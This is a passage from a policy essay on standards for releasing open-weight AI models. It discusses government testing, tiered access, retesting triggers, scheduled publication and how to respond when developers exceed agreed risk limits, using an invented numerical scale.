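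Government testing also has gaps. Semafor's *View* reported in August 2026 that the White House was asking developers for their most powerful models 30 days before release, but didn't plan to publish the details of its assessments. Semafor's columnist thinks this secrecy is partly reasonable, because the assessments are mainly meant to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. But it prevents other developers and the public from checking claims that a new model is on par with existing ones. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only top-tier American products, which leaves out most of the open-weight models that developers use as a baseline.

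Closed rival models are the hardest to check. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators such as METR inside leading companies, with employee-like access. An evaluator working inside two companies could compare their hidden safeguards without either company seeing the other's. But the companies would still control the terms, as OpenAI did when METR reviewed its tests of gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement.

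### Tiers of openness

Most of these repairs assume that a developer either publishes the weights or doesn't. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for a range of options, with openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models would stay fully open. Models that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, without getting its weights.

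Özcan and colleagues reject precedent as a reason to release a model openly. They point out that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under strict protections because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. Under their rule, DeepSeek's release would not have justified opening a model like Opus 4.

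Fixed thresholds between tiers stop risk from slowly accumulating, but they don't stop a defector from publishing everything on the first day. Vetting researchers and running sandboxes also costs money, and a single vetted researcher who leaked the weights would defeat the arrangement. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access.

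Someone must also decide which tier a model belongs in, and experts can disagree even within one field. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised design tools and found limited present danger, while the RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A developer could choose the assessor with the less alarming view. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to set the thresholds because formal international standards take too long, but they note that the institutes have very different priorities.

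Tse and colleagues tie the amount of testing to how a release compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those that match them need standard tests, and those well below them need only lighter measures. But an open-weight model can be well behind the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one people can download. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking when it came out, but it still gave attackers a more capable model than they could get before. Some of the releases that close a warning window would therefore get only light testing.

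The boundary also moves as closed models improve. An open model that matches the best closed ones today would face lighter tests if its developer released it six months later, even though it would be just as dangerous. The framework limits this with red lines that don't depend on the frontier, and it suspends the release of any model that crosses one.

They recommend releasing in stages as an option between full release and suspension. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, a later model than GLM-5.2. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time and testers a chance to object, but what attackers can eventually download still depends on the standard for the final step.

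### When to test again

A developer can also let risk grow by relying on an old assessment. Tse and colleagues ask developers to retest the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, post-training, design, ability to use tools and act on its own, or method of release.

They don't define a material change. A developer could make ten small updates, decide that none of them is material and never retest. Comparing each version with the last one that went through full testing would prevent this, because the ten updates would count together. This would require more testing, including the expensive kind in which developers retrain a model as an attacker might.

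All five triggers concern the developer's own model, so none responds to a rival's release or to the total risk. Tse and colleagues partly cover this by advising developers to review periodically whether the general rise in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. A developer might conclude from such a review that rising risk calls for a stricter threshold, or that the threshold is out of date because everyone else has passed it. Requiring developers to justify any loosening by something other than competitors' models, such as better defences, would rule out the second conclusion.

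### Publishing on a schedule

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, in Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), want American laboratories to publish more open-weight models. The laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on safety and on preventing others from copying their models. In return, the memo would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear that others will train on those models.

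This could help maintain the standard, since every scheduled release would come with outside tests. But the memo also calls for models strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, which requires a comparison with the best existing open model. It describes the zone in which a model is strong enough, safe enough and no threat to a company's secrets as "narrow".

On the invented scale, suppose the best Chinese open model is at 100 and the evaluators' safety limit is 120. American laboratories can release any model in between. Each stronger Chinese release shrinks that range, and when one reaches 121, no model is both competitive and safe enough. If the evaluators held to 120, the schedule would stop. If they asked only whether the new model was more dangerous than the Chinese one, the schedule would continue, and each side would keep exceeding the other's latest release.

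The zone would last longer if a model could become more useful without becoming more dangerous. Moonshot tried this by filtering hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and Thinking Machines Lab is researching the same idea, though it says the question is unsettled. A laboratory could also avoid the bargain by not claiming the exemption.

### What if others ignore the standard?

The main objection to any fixed limit is that it binds only the developers who accept it, and their customers may move to those who don't. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights argued that restrictions would push development abroad, according to *Cui Bono*, an August 2026 essay on the dispute. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that the United States will cede the open-weight ecosystem to China unless it makes safer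 open models a national priority.

If careful developers stopped publishing open-weight models, honest users could end up with models that protect them less. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It also cites a 2025 CAISI study in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two American closed models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

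Mowshowitz replies that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. Someone could still reasonably accept more risk in exchange for openness. But his point means that anyone who objects to every possible limit is choosing to accept the risk, and should defend that choice.

A fixed limit also affects few developers at first, because most models are far below any plausible limit and can be published as before. The burden on developers who comply grows as others move further past the limit, because the gap between what the two groups can offer widens.

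Some of the developers expected to defect, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have also begun to write or adopt limits. They may not keep to them, but we can no longer safely predict that Chinese developers will ignore every standard.

The closed developers' commercial interests are also a good reason to have someone else set the limit. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many safety concerns are sincere, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

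A compromise could answer much of the objection. Suppose the fixed limit is 110 and a defector publishes an open-weight model at 120. Regulators could let other developers match that model after outside tests, but not exceed it. Careful developers could then compete again. By contrast, under the earlier rule that allowed steps of 3 points, twelve more releases could have raised the level from 120 to 156.

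Every developer would have to compare its model with the defector's, not with the latest model to match it. In the earlier example, testing errors of 2 points kept pushing the level upwards. If the reference stays at 120, those errors cannot take a release above 122.

This exception should cover only misuse, since every unsafe system adds to the risk of accidents and loss of control. Limited this way, it would stop careful developers from adding to the damage after a defection. The standard would still be 10 points looser than before, and a second defector could loosen it again.
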